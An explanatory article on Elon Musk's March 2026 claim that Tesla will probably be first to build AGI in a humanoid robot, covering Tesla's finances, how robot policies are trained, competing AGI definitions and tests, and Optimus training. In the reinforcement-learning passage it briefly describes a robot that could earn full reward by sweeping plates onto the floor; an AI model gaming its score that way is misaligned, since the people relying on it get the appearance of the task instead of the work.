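# Elon Musk's claim that Tesla will be first to build AGI in a humanoid robot

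## The post of 4 March 2026 and the background to it

Tesla is an American company that makes electric cars, large batteries and, so far only in small numbers, a human-shaped robot named Optimus. On Wednesday 4 March 2026, its chief executive, Elon Musk, claimed that Tesla would probably be the first company to put artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches people across the full range of tasks, into such a body. "Tesla will be one of the companies to make AGI", he wrote on X, the social network he owns, "and probably the first to make it in humanoid/atom-shaping form". Kollmann (2026) gives this as the entire post in *Elon Musk*. Musk did not say when Tesla would achieve this, define AGI or offer any evidence.

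The sentence makes two claims, and one could come true without the other. The first, which Musk stated without qualification, is that Tesla will be "one of the companies" to make AGI. This would still be true if OpenAI, Google DeepMind or several other companies got there earlier. The second, which he qualified with "probably", is that Tesla will be the first to make AGI in humanoid form. A rival could have AGI running in a data centre for years without making this claim false, but it would be false if a rival got AGI into a working humanoid even a month before Tesla.

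The slash in "humanoid/atom-shaping" makes the phrase ambiguous. Kollmann took it to cover factory automation as well as Optimus, as did Kanchwala (2026) in *Elon Musk Claims Tesla Will Be Among First to Achieve AGI*. On that reading, a highly intelligent production line might count, even without a humanoid robot. Molla (2026), in *Musk says Tesla will be one of first companies to reach AGI*, and Ekpotu (2026), in *Elon Musk*, took the phrase to refer to Optimus alone.

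Musk's earlier use of the phrase suggests that it refers to the robot. In January he gave an interview to the Moonshots podcast at Tesla's Texas factory, and The Singju Post (2026) published the transcript. Asked about jobs, he said he expected AI to take over office work first, because it consists of "changing bits of information" and a computer can already do anything that involves typing and moving a mouse. He thought AI could already do half or more of those jobs and that only inertia was keeping people in them. All other work involves moving matter, and for that, he said, "You need the humanoid robots to shape atoms." The post used the same expression two months later, next to the word "humanoid".

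"Atoms" here means physical things, such as bricks, dishes and patients. Software is different because a company can copy a program a million times for almost nothing, while a million robots need a million sets of motors. Most software mistakes can also be undone, but a robot that drops a glass can't unbreak it.

A week after the post, Musk apparently made the same distinction between his own companies. According to Basenor's *Musk Recruits for AGI at Tesla & xAI* (2026), he invited engineers to apply to Tesla for "real-world AGI" and to xAI for "digital-world AGI". Basenor sells accessories to Tesla owners, so it is hardly a neutral source, but the wording fits what Musk had said in January.

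Musk had often talked about AGI before, mostly in connection with xAI, and Molla called this his most explicit claim for Tesla itself. In 2023 he had said that Tesla had figured out "some aspects of AGI". Electrek's *Musk claims Tesla will ‘make AGI’ after years of wrong AI predictions* (2026), published on the day of the post, recalled that remark and listed his missed deadlines. Ekpotu summarised the supporters' answer: Tesla collects billions of miles of driving data, owns large computing clusters, and designs the hardware and software together. The post offered no argument of this kind. Whether this one holds depends on how much of what a car learns is useful to a robot.

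### Tesla, Optimus and xAI

Most of Tesla's income still comes from cars. Its main experience of getting an AI to act in the physical world comes from Full Self-Driving (FSD), software that steers the car while a human driver supervises. Michigan Public's *Tesla profits slumped 46% last year, as it lost its crown* (2026) reported that Tesla now describes itself as a "physical AI company", with a value that is supposed to rest on self-driving, robotaxis and eventually humanoid robots.

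Musk announced Optimus in 2021. It has two legs, two arms and hands with fingers because people have designed their houses, tools and workplaces around bodies like that. Musk says it will eventually do anything from household chores to surgery. In January 2026, *Tesla reveals $2 billion investment in Elon Musk's xAI* (Mathews, 2026) described it as still largely experimental. No outside customer had one when Musk wrote his post, and in October he was aiming for customer deliveries in late 2027, according to *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026).

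xAI is the AI company that Musk founded in 2023. It makes Grok, a family of language models that competes with ChatGPT and Claude. Its position in March 2026 was unsettled. Musk's rocket company SpaceX had bought it only the month before, and now he was rebuilding it from the ground up, with two of its co-founders left, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain*, reported. Tesla had disclosed a $2 billion investment in xAI in January. So Musk was promising AGI from two companies with different shareholders, and xAI had told its own investors that it would build the AI for Optimus.

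### Tesla's business that week

Tesla's car business had a bad year in 2025. The quarterly figures in its *Q1 2026 Update* (2026) add up to 1,636,129 deliveries for the year, 9% fewer than in 2024, when deliveries had also fallen. The Chinese maker BYD delivered about 2.26 million battery-powered cars and overtook Tesla as the world's largest seller of them. Just Auto put Tesla's revenue for the year at $94.8 billion, down 3%, and its net income at $3.79 billion, down 46%. Tesla's annual revenue had never fallen before.

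One cause lay outside the company. A US tax credit for buyers of electric cars ended in September 2025, so people hurried to buy in the summer and bought fewer in the autumn. Musk's politics had also alienated many likely buyers. In a survey of more than 3,000 US consumers that Michigan Public cited, 37% had a negative view of Tesla and 27% a positive one, which is very unusual for a carmaker.

However, Tesla's revenue from energy generation and storage grew 27% in 2025, its free cash flow rose, and it ended the year with $44 billion in cash and investments. Deliveries in the first quarter of 2026, when Musk wrote the post, were 6% higher than in the same quarter of 2025, although that earlier quarter had been very weak.

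On 28 January, five weeks before the post, Musk told investors that Tesla would stop making the Model S and the Model X. Click2Houston's *Tesla annual profit plunges to lowest level since pandemic* (2026) reported that production would end in the second quarter. Musk described the move as an "honorable discharge". The Model S was the first car that Tesla built at its factory in Fremont, California. Ending the two models would reduce Tesla's volume only slightly, since all its models other than the Model 3 and Model Y together made up about 3% of deliveries in 2025. Tesla plans to use the freed floor space for a line designed to build a million Optimus robots a year, compared with the roughly 1.65 million vehicles that all its car factories built in 2025.

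On 4 March that line was still a plan. Ekpotu wrote on 6 March that Tesla had already converted the Fremont lines, but Tesla wrote in its update for the quarter that preparations for the factory would begin in the second quarter. Tesla expected to spend over $20 billion on factories, computing and other capital projects in 2026, up from about $8.5 billion in 2025.

Electrek put Tesla's market value at roughly $1.5 trillion, almost 400 times its 2025 profit, and argued that this price rests entirely on the idea that Tesla is an AI and robotics company. "Entirely" is hard to prove, but investors would not pay 400 times earnings for a carmaker with shrinking sales unless they expected it to become something else. Musk's post about AGI in a humanoid robot appeals to that existing expectation.

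### How a modern robot works

Suppose a robot has to clear a table after dinner. There are four plates, some glasses, cutlery and a crumpled napkin, and the dishwasher is across the room.

The older way to do this is to write a program that finds the plate, calculates where to grip it, plans a path for the arm and closes the fingers. This works extremely well in a car factory, where every part arrives at the same spot facing the same way. But at a dinner table, plates may overlap or a fork may be under a napkin, and no programmer can list every such case in advance.

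Newer robots use a **policy**, a trained neural network that turns what the robot senses into movements. In the table example, the inputs are camera images, the current angle of each joint and perhaps the pressure on the fingertips. The output is a list of numbers that sets each joint's target position for the next fraction of a second. The robot moves a little, the cameras take new pictures, and the process repeats, typically many times a second. The policy is usually written π(*a* | *o*), the probability of taking action *a* given observation *o*. Nobody writes rules about plates, so whatever the policy has learned about them is stored in the network's numerical weights. The hard part is finding good values for those weights.

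One way to find good values for the weights is **teleoperation**, the control of a robot by a person at a distance. An operator with a headset and hand controllers steers the robot through clearing the table several hundred times, while the robot records what its cameras saw and what the operator did at each moment. Training then adjusts the weights until the network, given the same images, produces nearly the same movements. This is reliable but slow, since an hour of data takes an hour of an operator's time and an hour of a robot's. The recordings also contain hardly any examples of picking a fork up off the floor, because a skilled operator rarely drops one. When the robot makes a small mistake, it ends up in a situation it has no examples for and tends to make a bigger one.

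Companies also use teleoperation in demonstrations. A robot clearing a table under a person's control can look exactly like one doing it by itself.

In **reinforcement learning**, the robot learns from a score instead of a teacher. It tries to clear the table and gets points for each dish that reaches the dishwasher, and the training procedure makes the movements that led to high scores more likely next time. A robot can become better than any human operator this way. The score has to be chosen carefully, because a robot that gets points for an empty table could earn full points by sweeping all the plates onto the floor. Tesla already uses the method for cars, and its first-quarter update describes an improved reinforcement learning stage in FSD training, aimed at rare situations on the road.

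Learning by trial and error takes an enormous number of trials, and the early ones go very badly, so much of it happens in **simulation**, a software copy of the robot, the room and the physics. Thousands of simulated robots can practise at once without damaging anything real. The weakness is that the copy differs from the real kitchen. Simulators handle a stiff leg on a flat floor quite well, but a greasy plate slipping between two soft fingertips is much harder to simulate accurately. Engineers partly compensate by randomly varying friction, weight and lighting during training, so that the policy cannot depend on any one value being correct.

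A policy trained only in these ways may clear tables very well and still have no way of responding to a new request. A **vision-language-action model** is a policy built on a model already trained on a huge quantity of images and text. Engineers train that model further on robot recordings until it can turn camera images and an instruction into movements. If someone tells it to clear the table but leave a half-full glass, it has a chance of getting this right even if no operator ever demonstrated it, because the underlying model has already linked those words to pictures of half-full glasses. It still has to learn how hard to squeeze the glass from robot data, because web pages contain very little about force and touch.

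The supporters' argument about driving data has the same difficulty. By Basenor's count, Tesla's cars had covered more than 8.4 billion miles with FSD by the start of March 2026. But driving involves avoiding contact with objects, and a robot has to handle them to clear a table. Musk himself conceded in October that Tesla lacked training data for the humanoid and needed 10,000 to 20,000 robots practising to produce it, according to *Musk says training Tesla’s Optimus robots is like raising a toddler* (Stanciuc, 2026).

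All of these methods aim at **generalisation**, which is success at tasks, objects or places that were not in the training data. A robot that trained on white plates needs only a little generalisation to handle blue ones. It needs much more to work in a stranger's kitchen, where the dishwasher opens the other way and a cat may be in the way. A video of a robot clearing one table in its maker's laboratory does not show that the robot can generalise.

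Reliability makes it harder still, because the chances of success with each object multiply. If a robot handles each object correctly 95% of the time, and each attempt is independent, it will clear a table of ten objects without a mistake about 60% of the time. At 99% per object, the figure is about 90%. For the claim in Musk's post to hold, the same robot must also be able to do other tasks, such as making the bed and inspecting a leaking tap, without having been trained on that bed or that tap.

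## What would count as AGI in a humanoid robot

Most published definitions of AGI cover only mental abilities, which makes them a poor fit for a claim about a robot. Optimus could meet one of these definitions even if it couldn't pick up an object. A definition that also required physical work would rule out any chatbot, however capable. Musk did not say in the post which kind he meant, and the choice affects both what Tesla has to build and who else could build it first.

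### Definitions of a mind

According to Molla, Musk typically uses "AGI" to mean technology that is smarter than the smartest human. This is a paraphrase, and Musk may have meant something looser in March, but taken literally it is an extremely high standard. Many researchers would call such a machine superintelligent and would apply the term AGI to much less capable ones. The definition also covers only intellect, so a machine might meet it and still be bad at physical tasks such as cooking.

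Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder who helped popularise the term AGI, sets a much lower minimum. His scale, as reported in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, runs from minimal AGI through full AGI to superintelligence. Neither of the first two levels requires a body. A minimal AGI can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically do, while a full AGI covers the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories and symphonies.

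Legg also co-wrote *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which sets out a more detailed scale. It grades systems on performance (how well a system does a task compared with people) and generality (how many kinds of task it does that well). The paper treats "Competent AGI" as the level closest to the usual idea of AGI. A system at this level matches or outperforms the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. "Skilled" means having the relevant skill, so an AI's English writing would be compared only with that of people fluent in English. The latest version, from September 2025, still holds that physical ability makes a system more general but is not a prerequisite for AGI.

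Google DeepMind published a successor on 16 March 2026, twelve days after Musk's post, that brings physical ability back into the assessment. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides intelligence into ten faculties and proposes to compare AI systems with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. A system that lags behind people in even one faculty would not match the generality of human intelligence. One faculty is "generation", the ability to produce outputs, which includes controlling a body or a robot as well as writing, speaking and using a computer. The paper leaves open how to combine these components into one score. If evaluators simply average them, excellent writing could offset very poor control of a robot's hands. The paper also leaves touch and smell out of its detailed list, while noting that both could be highly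 useful for cooking or manufacturing.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) deliberately leaves out physical ability. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", measured with tasks adapted from human intelligence tests. The closest task to a motor test is moving a mouse pointer quickly and accurately. Ten mental abilities count for 10% each, and a total of 100% means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Both got zero for storing new long-term memories, which a household robot would need to do to remember where the plates go. The project page still showed GPT-5 as the latest model in August 2026, so the published scores are out of date.

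Hendrycks and colleagues based their definition of AGI on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard classification of human abilities. The version listed in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) has sixteen broad abilities, four of which concern touch or movement. Hendrycks and colleagues left these out because they wanted to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors and motors. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for a system that does almost all tasks, including physical work, better and more cheaply than people. Musk's promises for Optimus are much closer to Replacement AI than to their definition of AGI.

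OpenAI's charter leaves it unclear whether AGI must be able to do physical work. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and a lot of valuable work is physical. But as Morris and colleagues point out, OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021, which suggests that it did not mean to include physical work.

There is a good argument for leaving bodies out of the definition of AGI. A person who becomes paralysed does not become less intelligent, and it would be odd to hold software to a stricter standard. But some researchers think a mind can only learn certain things about the world by acting in it, and Morris and colleagues accept that this may be true. In that case, a body would be a means of reaching AGI but still not part of its definition. A third group defines AGI as an AI that can do everything a human can do, which taken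 literally includes physical work such as fitting a tap. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) cites this definition to attack it, and questions whether humans are general in that sense.

This dispute hardly matters for Musk's claim about the robot, because he specified a form that shapes atoms. A robot that can't manipulate physical objects would not meet that description.

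### Tests that need hands

Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed the simplest physical test in 2010. A robot must enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. It has to find the machine, the coffee, the water and a mug, and work out which buttons to press. Almost any adult can do this, but a robot can't do it by memorising one kitchen. The test is informal, with no time limit or set number of houses. It also covers only one task, so a company could pass by training a robot to make coffee in thousands of kitchens, even if the robot could do nothing else.

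Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a long-standing critic of AI hype, made the test harder. At the end of May 2022, the day after Musk had said that he expected AGI by 2029, Marcus offered him a bet of $100,000. The terms are in Marcus's open letter *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*. Musk would win if, in 2029, AI could do at least three of these five things:

- watch a film and explain accurately what is going on, including the characters' conflicts and motives
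- read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text
- work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language, without just gluing existing libraries together
- turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a symbolic form that a computer can check

In June 2024 Marcus added that a single system must do all three, since three separate systems would obviously not be general. The entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa matched the stake, and others raised the pool to $500,000. Musk did not reply. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) wrote that Musk should either take the bet or admit that his pronouncements were off-the-cuff hunches.

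Cooking is the only one of the five tasks that needs a body, and Musk could have won the half million with an AI that couldn't cook. AI has improved enormously at the other four tasks since 2022. A win would have supported his claim that AGI is coming, but not his claim about a humanoid robot.

Cooking is the most relevant task for Optimus. It involves heat, knives and slippery food, and every kitchen is different. In the same letter, Marcus told Musk that a general-purpose home robot would need far more intelligence than a self-driving car, because each home has its own layout and dangers while roads are much the same from one town to the next. But he did not define "competent". One judge might accept scrambled eggs in three kitchens, while another might want a three-course dinner in fifty. Marcus and Brundage later bet on whether AI will manage eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, and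 *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* leaves such decisions to a panel of judges.

The most precise physical condition is in the forecasting site Metaculus' question *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which needs exact rules so that it can be settled. Under the March 2026 wording, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, one software system must get through a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to unmask it as a machine, and average at least 90% on a broad set of academic questions. It must also assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, by itself from human-readable instructions, though one demonstration is enough.

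*When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on the prediction market Manifold, gives the remaining conditions. The system must solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems with its first answer. It must also be "unified", so that it can, for example, describe its progress aloud while it builds the car. The developers can settle the question with a "confident credible statement" and no public demonstration, a rule that would have to be applied carefully if the developer were Musk.

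The Metaculus rules don't require a humanoid robot. The software only needs "appropriate actuators", so two arms bolted to a bench would be enough. In mid-March 2026 the forecasters' estimate for the first such system was September 2032, and by early December it was 15 April 2030.

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Toward Embodied AGI*, offer a scale in place of a single test. They define embodied AGI as AI with a body that interacts in a human-like way and does diverse, open-ended tasks in the real world as well as people do. Their five levels follow the ones for self-driving cars:

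1. The robot reliably does one task, such as grasping objects, even if the lighting or layout changes.
2. It breaks an instruction into steps, such as grasping and then cutting, but only within a fixed set of skills.
3. It handles very different kinds of task and reacts to changes as they happen, but is unreliable on entirely new ones.
4. It copes with a broad range of tasks that it has never seen.
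5. It can meet a wide spectrum of people's daily needs without human intervention, and it has self-awareness and an understanding of social relationships.

In May 2025, Wang and Sun placed the whole field between levels 1 and 2 of their scale. Level 4 seems the right bar for Musk's claim because it is the first at which the robot generalises to open-ended work. Level 5 adds self-awareness, which nobody knows how to test and which a robot doesn't obviously need for jobs such as fixing a tap. A claim of AGI based on level 3 would call for caution. Wang and Sun call that level an early stage of general-purpose embodied intelligence and compare it with a car that handles complex traffic while a human monitors it. Tesla already sells FSD on those terms, so it could plausibly announce AGI in a robot that also needs supervision.

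### How the verdict changes with the test

One hypothetical robot, the talker, reasons better than any person and can discuss any film, but it drops eggs and can't fit a screw. Another, the cook, can make a decent dinner in any kitchen but can't follow the plot of a film or write a program.

| Test | The talker | The cook |
|---|---|---|
| Musk's usual meaning, per Molla | Passes | Fails |
| Legg's minimal AGI, per The Decoder | Passes | Fails |
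| Competent AGI, Morris and colleagues | Passes | Fails |
| Ten faculties, Burnell and colleagues | Depends on the scoring | Fails |
| AGI score, Hendrycks and colleagues | Passes | Fails |
| Wozniak's coffee test | Fails | Passes |
| The 2022 wager, Marcus | Passes with four of five | Fails with one of five |
| The Metaculus question | Fails on the model car | Fails on the conversation |
| Five levels, Wang and Sun | Below level 1 | About level 2 |

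On a literal reading, a humanoid robot that only sees and talks could count. Once any company has an AGI in a data centre, a robotics lab could connect it to a humanoid's cameras and loudspeaker in an afternoon. This reading makes it harder for Tesla to be first, because almost anybody could do this, and somebody may have done so already. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner notes that serious people announced the arrival of AGI in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others think it is a decade or more away. She argues that AI's abilities are now so uneven that different definitions of AGI could be met at very different times. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd judges current AI to be "impressively general, but not yet AGI".

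A broad reading of "atom-shaping" causes a similar problem. If the phrase includes factory systems, as Kollmann and Kanchwala thought, or even cars, Tesla has more ways to succeed, since it already owns factories and builds cars by the million. But its rivals also have more ways to succeed, because they no longer need a humanoid. An AGI that runs a robot arm in a chemistry laboratory could qualify before Optimus does. Cars fit the phrase poorly anyway, since driving doesn't normally change the shape of anything.

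A robot's intelligence may not all be inside the robot. A small, fast policy on board could move the hands while a much larger model in a data centre does the planning. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools and modules, so by that rule the combination counts as one AI. The "unified" condition in the Metaculus question is a sensible check on whether the parts work together. If the robot can explain why it is putting a pan down, and stops when someone objects, the planning and the movement are probably connected properly.

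Initiative also matters more for a robot than for a chatbot. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) criticises the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues for leaving unclear whether performing well on request is enough. This makes little difference for a system that answers questions, but a competent robot cook has to turn off the gas when a pan catches fire, even if nobody has told it to.

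### What "probably the first" requires

"Probably" means a chance above one half, so a company can be the favourite and still probably not be first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Tesla has a 30% chance of being first and five rivals have 14% each. Tesla is more than twice as likely to be first as any other company, but there is a 70% chance that one of the rivals will be first.

A simple model shows how far ahead Tesla would have to be. Suppose that each company has a small, constant chance per month of succeeding, independently of the others. Call Tesla's chance *r* and the rivals' chances *r*₁ to *r*ₙ. Tesla's chance of being first is then approximately

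*r* / (*r* + *r*₁ + … + *r*ₙ)

which is above one half only if *r* is larger than all the rivals' chances added together. Against one equal rival, Tesla needs only a slight edge. Against five equal rivals, it has to be more than five times as likely as each of them to succeed in any given month. The number of serious competitors therefore matters a great deal, even if none of them is as good as Tesla.

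These figures assume that some company eventually builds AGI in a humanoid robot. If the claim had a deadline, it could also fail because no company met it. If the chance of that were 20%, again an invented number, Tesla would need more than a 62.5% chance of being first in the remaining 80% of cases to have an overall chance above one half. Musk's post sets no deadline, which makes his claim easier to defend and harder to check.

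Companies hire each other's engineers and copy published methods, so a breakthrough at one could soon reach all of them. The first to build AGI in a humanoid robot might then be whichever company already had a good robot body, which is one of the better arguments for Tesla.

The odds also depend on what "make" means. One demonstration satisfies the Metaculus question, and Morris and colleagues argue that a system can be AGI before anyone deploys it. By either standard, a start-up with one excellent prototype beats a company with a factory for a million robots. If "make" means manufacture in quantity, the factory becomes a large advantage.

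Whether Musk was justified in saying "probably" depends on the evidence about Tesla and its competitors, not on who eventually wins. If Tesla had a 60% chance, he would have been right to use the word, even though a rival would still win 40% of the time. If Tesla won from a 30% chance, he would have been lucky.

### Conditions that an outsider could check

Musk claimed both general intelligence and a body that can use it, so a fair test has to combine a mental standard with a physical one. On an ordinary reading, the claim about the robot comes true if outsiders can observe all of the following:

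1. The AI that runs the robot does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the median skilled adult.
2. The robot cooks an ordinary meal in homes that it has never seen and that Tesla did not choose.
3. It does other physical jobs on request, including some that were not in its training data.
4. No person controls it remotely during the test.
5. Its success rate over many attempts, with the failures counted, is close to that of a person doing the same work.
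6. Tesla made the AI as well as the body, and no other company's humanoid met the first five conditions earlier.

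## How Tesla trains Optimus

Tesla plans to train Optimus by having it imitate people first and then practise by itself, in simulation and with real robots. The aim is a policy that generalises, which a robot would need to cook in a stranger's kitchen. Outsiders know this plan mostly from earnings calls, posts and talks by Tesla's engineers, and workers who spoke to journalists. Tesla has not disclosed how many hours of recordings it has, how big the network is or how often Optimus succeeds at a task it never trained on.

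### Recording people at work

Tesla started with teleoperation and motion-capture suits, which record how the wearer's limbs move. In 2024 it advertised for "data collection operators" to walk for more than seven hours a day in a suit and a virtual-reality headset, for up to $48 an hour. Applicants had to be between 5 feet 7 inches and 5 feet 11 inches tall. Optimus is about 5 feet 8 inches, so their movements would have needed little conversion to fit the robot.

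In May 2025 Milan Kovac, who ran the Optimus programme at the time, wrote on X that the robot could now learn a large part of a task directly from first-person videos of people. This made new tasks much quicker to add than teleoperation alone did. He next wanted the robot to learn from ordinary internet videos filmed by bystanders, and to become more reliable through reinforcement learning. Kovac left Tesla in June. Business Insider reported in August that managers had told staff in late June to rely mainly on cameras instead of suits and teleoperation. Workers wore a helmet and a backpack carrying five cameras, and filmed themselves doing jobs such as folding a T-shirt.

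Filming people is cheaper than teleoperation because it doesn't occupy a robot, and it can continue while engineers are still redesigning the robot. But unlike a teleoperation recording, a video doesn't include the commands that moved the robot's joints. Tesla has to estimate where the person's fingers were, then work out which movements of Optimus's joints would have had the same effect. Both estimates get worse when the object hides the fingers, as it does in most grips, and neither captures how hard the person squeezed.

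Tesla doesn't seem to have given up the suits altogether. In September 2026 an investigation by the technology site The Information, summarised in Le Fil IA's *Les employés de Tesla rechignent à former les robots humanoïdes Optimus* (2026), reported that some employees were reluctant to train machines that might take their jobs. *Tesla : des employés ont rechigné à former les robots humanoïdes Optimus* (Rochefort, 2026) described factory workers putting on suits to teach the robot their movements. According to Sky TG24's *Protesta dei lavoratori Tesla contro l'addestramento dei robot Optimus* (2026), the discontent was strong enough to make managers change their approach. In October Business Insider again described trainers at Fremont in camera helmets, a report that Stanciuc repeated but had not verified. Tesla may have used both suits and cameras all along, or it may have switched back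 and forth between them.

The reluctance could affect the data as well as morale. Workers who fit wiring harnesses all day are the best people to film doing that job, but they also have the most obvious reason to refuse.

Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software team, said on the July 2026 earnings call that Tesla has "a broad fleet of humans" in its factories and that Optimus can learn quite a bit from observing them, as quoted in PYMNTS's *Tesla Says Optimus Is the First Robot That Learns by Watching* (2026). *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026) lists two other sources of human data that he described on the call: demonstrations by a dedicated collection team and internet videos of people handling things. Tesla has not said how much each source contributes.

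### From camera images to movements

Elluswamy described FSD's design in an October 2025 talk at the International Conference on Computer Vision. One network takes in the camera images and outputs steering and acceleration. There are no separate programs for spotting a pedestrian, predicting where she will walk and planning a route around her. He gave the example of a large puddle in the car's lane. A programmer writing rules for this would have to decide how bad it is to drive through a puddle compared with briefly using an empty oncoming lane. Drivers make that choice without a formula, and a network can learn it from their examples.

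According to Elluswamy, 30 seconds of input from the cameras and other sensors comes to about two billion tokens, the small units that engineers divide data into for a network. The network has to reduce these to two numbers, one for steering and one for speed.

Tesla uses the same general approach for Optimus, except that the output is targets for dozens of joints. Kovac wrote in 2025 that a single network on the robot ran all the tasks in his video and that people could request each one by voice or text. This setup resembles a vision-language-action model, although Tesla has not published the design.

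An approach like this needs a lot of data because engineers usually correct a single large network's mistakes by training it again on more examples. If the robot drops a glass, they collect more examples of glasses and retrain the network, whereas with a conventional program they could look for the faulty line of code.

### Practice inside a learned simulator

Some of those examples can come from a **world model**, a network that predicts what the cameras are likely to see next, given what they have seen so far and the movement the robot makes. Tesla can connect the policy and the world model in a loop. The policy outputs a movement, the world model generates the resulting images, and the policy processes them as it would real camera images.

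Elluswamy showed such a simulator for cars in his 2025 talk, along with generated scenes of Optimus moving through a factory. Tesla already relies on the car version. On the first-quarter earnings call (Tesla, *Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026), he said the team takes moments when a person had to intervene and simulates what would have happened if they hadn't. The results help Tesla decide whether to expand its driverless taxi service.

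For training robots, a learned simulator has an advantage over a hand-built one because nobody has to write down the physics of a crumpled napkin. But it can only reproduce what its training data contained. If nearly all the recordings show people holding plates successfully, the simulated plate may stay in the robot's hand when a real one would slide out. Reinforcement learning makes this worse because it rewards any movement that works in the simulator, including movements that fail on a real robot. Engineers therefore need recordings of real robots dropping plates, and Tesla needs many robots to collect them.

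### The Optimus Academy

On the October 2026 earnings call, Musk and Elluswamy described the stage that is supposed to supply these recordings. *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表* (胡, 2026) reported that a Tesla executive said the team was building a reinforcement learning loop. Optimus gets its basic training from human data and then does a large amount of "self-play", both in simulation and in the real world. The term comes from programs that got better at games by playing against copies of themselves, but Optimus has no opponent, so here it means practice.

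The robots will practise in what Musk calls the Optimus Academy. He compared them to toddlers, who start out wobbly and learn by playing, and said that "we actually need Optimus to play at scale". According to Stanciuc, Elluswamy used the word "bootstrap" for this process, because Tesla has to build the robots before it can get the data that would make them good.

After a robot practises a task, something has to score the attempt and someone has to put everything back for the next one. A robot that has loaded four plates into a dishwasher can't practise loading again until the plates are back on the table. It could practise unloading them itself, but not if it has broken a plate. If one attendant could look after ten robots, 20,000 robots working two shifts a day would need 4,000 attendants. Tesla has not explained how it will handle the scoring or the resetting.

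Physical Intelligence, a robotics start-up in San Francisco, has shown that this order of training can work. In November 2025 it published *π\*₀.₆*, a model that learned first from demonstrations and then from its own scored attempts, with human operators correcting some of its mistakes. On some of the hardest tasks, the added practice more than doubled successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours. These gains were on tasks the robots had practised. For a robot to handle unfamiliar tasks and places, it needs training on a wide variety of both.

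### What carries over from the cars

Tesla starts with computing power and engineering experience that few robotics start-ups can match. Its training computers serve both its cars and Optimus, and it expects to have 400 megawatts of them by the end of 2026, according to 凤凰网's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026), a report on the December shareholder meeting. Its engineers know how to train a network on video from several cameras, run it on a small chip and search a huge archive for rare events.

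FSD's spread to new countries is also encouraging for Tesla. Elluswamy said in April that the Dutch version used the same architecture and training procedure as the American one, with some European data added, and that he expected the same method to work elsewhere. If the method is that general, it may work for a robot too, and it probably already helps Optimus walk through a factory without bumping into anything. But driving requires the same two outputs in both countries, and a robot needs a different set of outputs to pick up an egg.

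The driving data carries over much less well. Tesla says its cars produce the equivalent of 500 years of non-stop driving every day. Each second includes a record of how the driver used the wheel and pedals, so customers supply complete demonstrations just by driving. When they take over from FSD, they also mark a probable mistake. Customers have paid for these cars, but Optimus has no such fleet, so Tesla must pay for every robot in the Academy and the people who supervise them, and come up with tasks for the robots to do.

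Tesla would regain the best of these advantages if it sold robots in large numbers. A million robots in homes and warehouses would produce data all day at their owners' expense. But Tesla first has to make the robot good enough to sell.

### An unfinished architecture and a new chip

Musk said in October that Tesla was also still working through problems with the AI architecture, Lambert reported. "Architecture" means the design of the network, including how it combines images with instructions, how much memory it has and how quickly it reacts. Musk did not name the problems. According to 胡, he said a lot of AI work remained before the robot would be really useful at open-ended tasks, the kind that matter for AGI.

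This concession is significant because, if Tesla had a working design and lacked only data, its progress would depend mainly on how fast it could build robots. With an unsettled design, it might fill an academy with 20,000 robots and find that they stop improving. But changing the design wouldn't make the recordings useless. Tesla planned a "complete overhaul" of the FSD architecture for version 15, which began to reach North American drivers in November 2026, and old driving videos can train a new network as well as an old one.

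Tesla's next onboard chip, AI5, should give Optimus more computing power. Musk said in April that it would go into Optimus and data centres first, because the current chip, AI4, was good enough for the cars. A robot can't rely on a data centre for all its computing. If it loses its connection while carrying a pan of hot oil, it still has to put the pan down safely. Musk wants Optimus to be able to work for several hours without guidance from a larger AI, and he has suggested Grok to provide that guidance.

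Part of the difference a chip can make comes from its memory. Suppose the policy has 10 billion weights of one byte each. They would fill 10 of the 16 gigabytes available to each AI4 chip. If the chip must read every weight for each decision, and makes 20 decisions a second, it must move 200 gigabytes a second. A chip with more memory and faster access to it can run a larger network at the same speed, or the same network faster. Either could help the robot respond when a glass starts to slip.

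*特斯拉 (TSLA) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2025), a transcript of Tesla's October 2025 earnings call, gives AI5's expected performance as 40 times that of AI4. A year later, Tesla put AI5's computing power at about ten times AI4's. The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean Tesla has reduced its expectations, because the two may measure different things, and only the lower one describes general computing power.

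Musk wants AI5 in Optimus around April 2027, and Tesla expects to produce the chip in volume in the second quarter of that year. 东方财富网's *FSD入华、与SpaceX合并进展、机器人量产，马斯克在股东大会回应一切* (2026) gives the fourth quarter as Musk's target for making a useful robot at scale. That leaves Tesla only about half a year for training and testing on the new chip.

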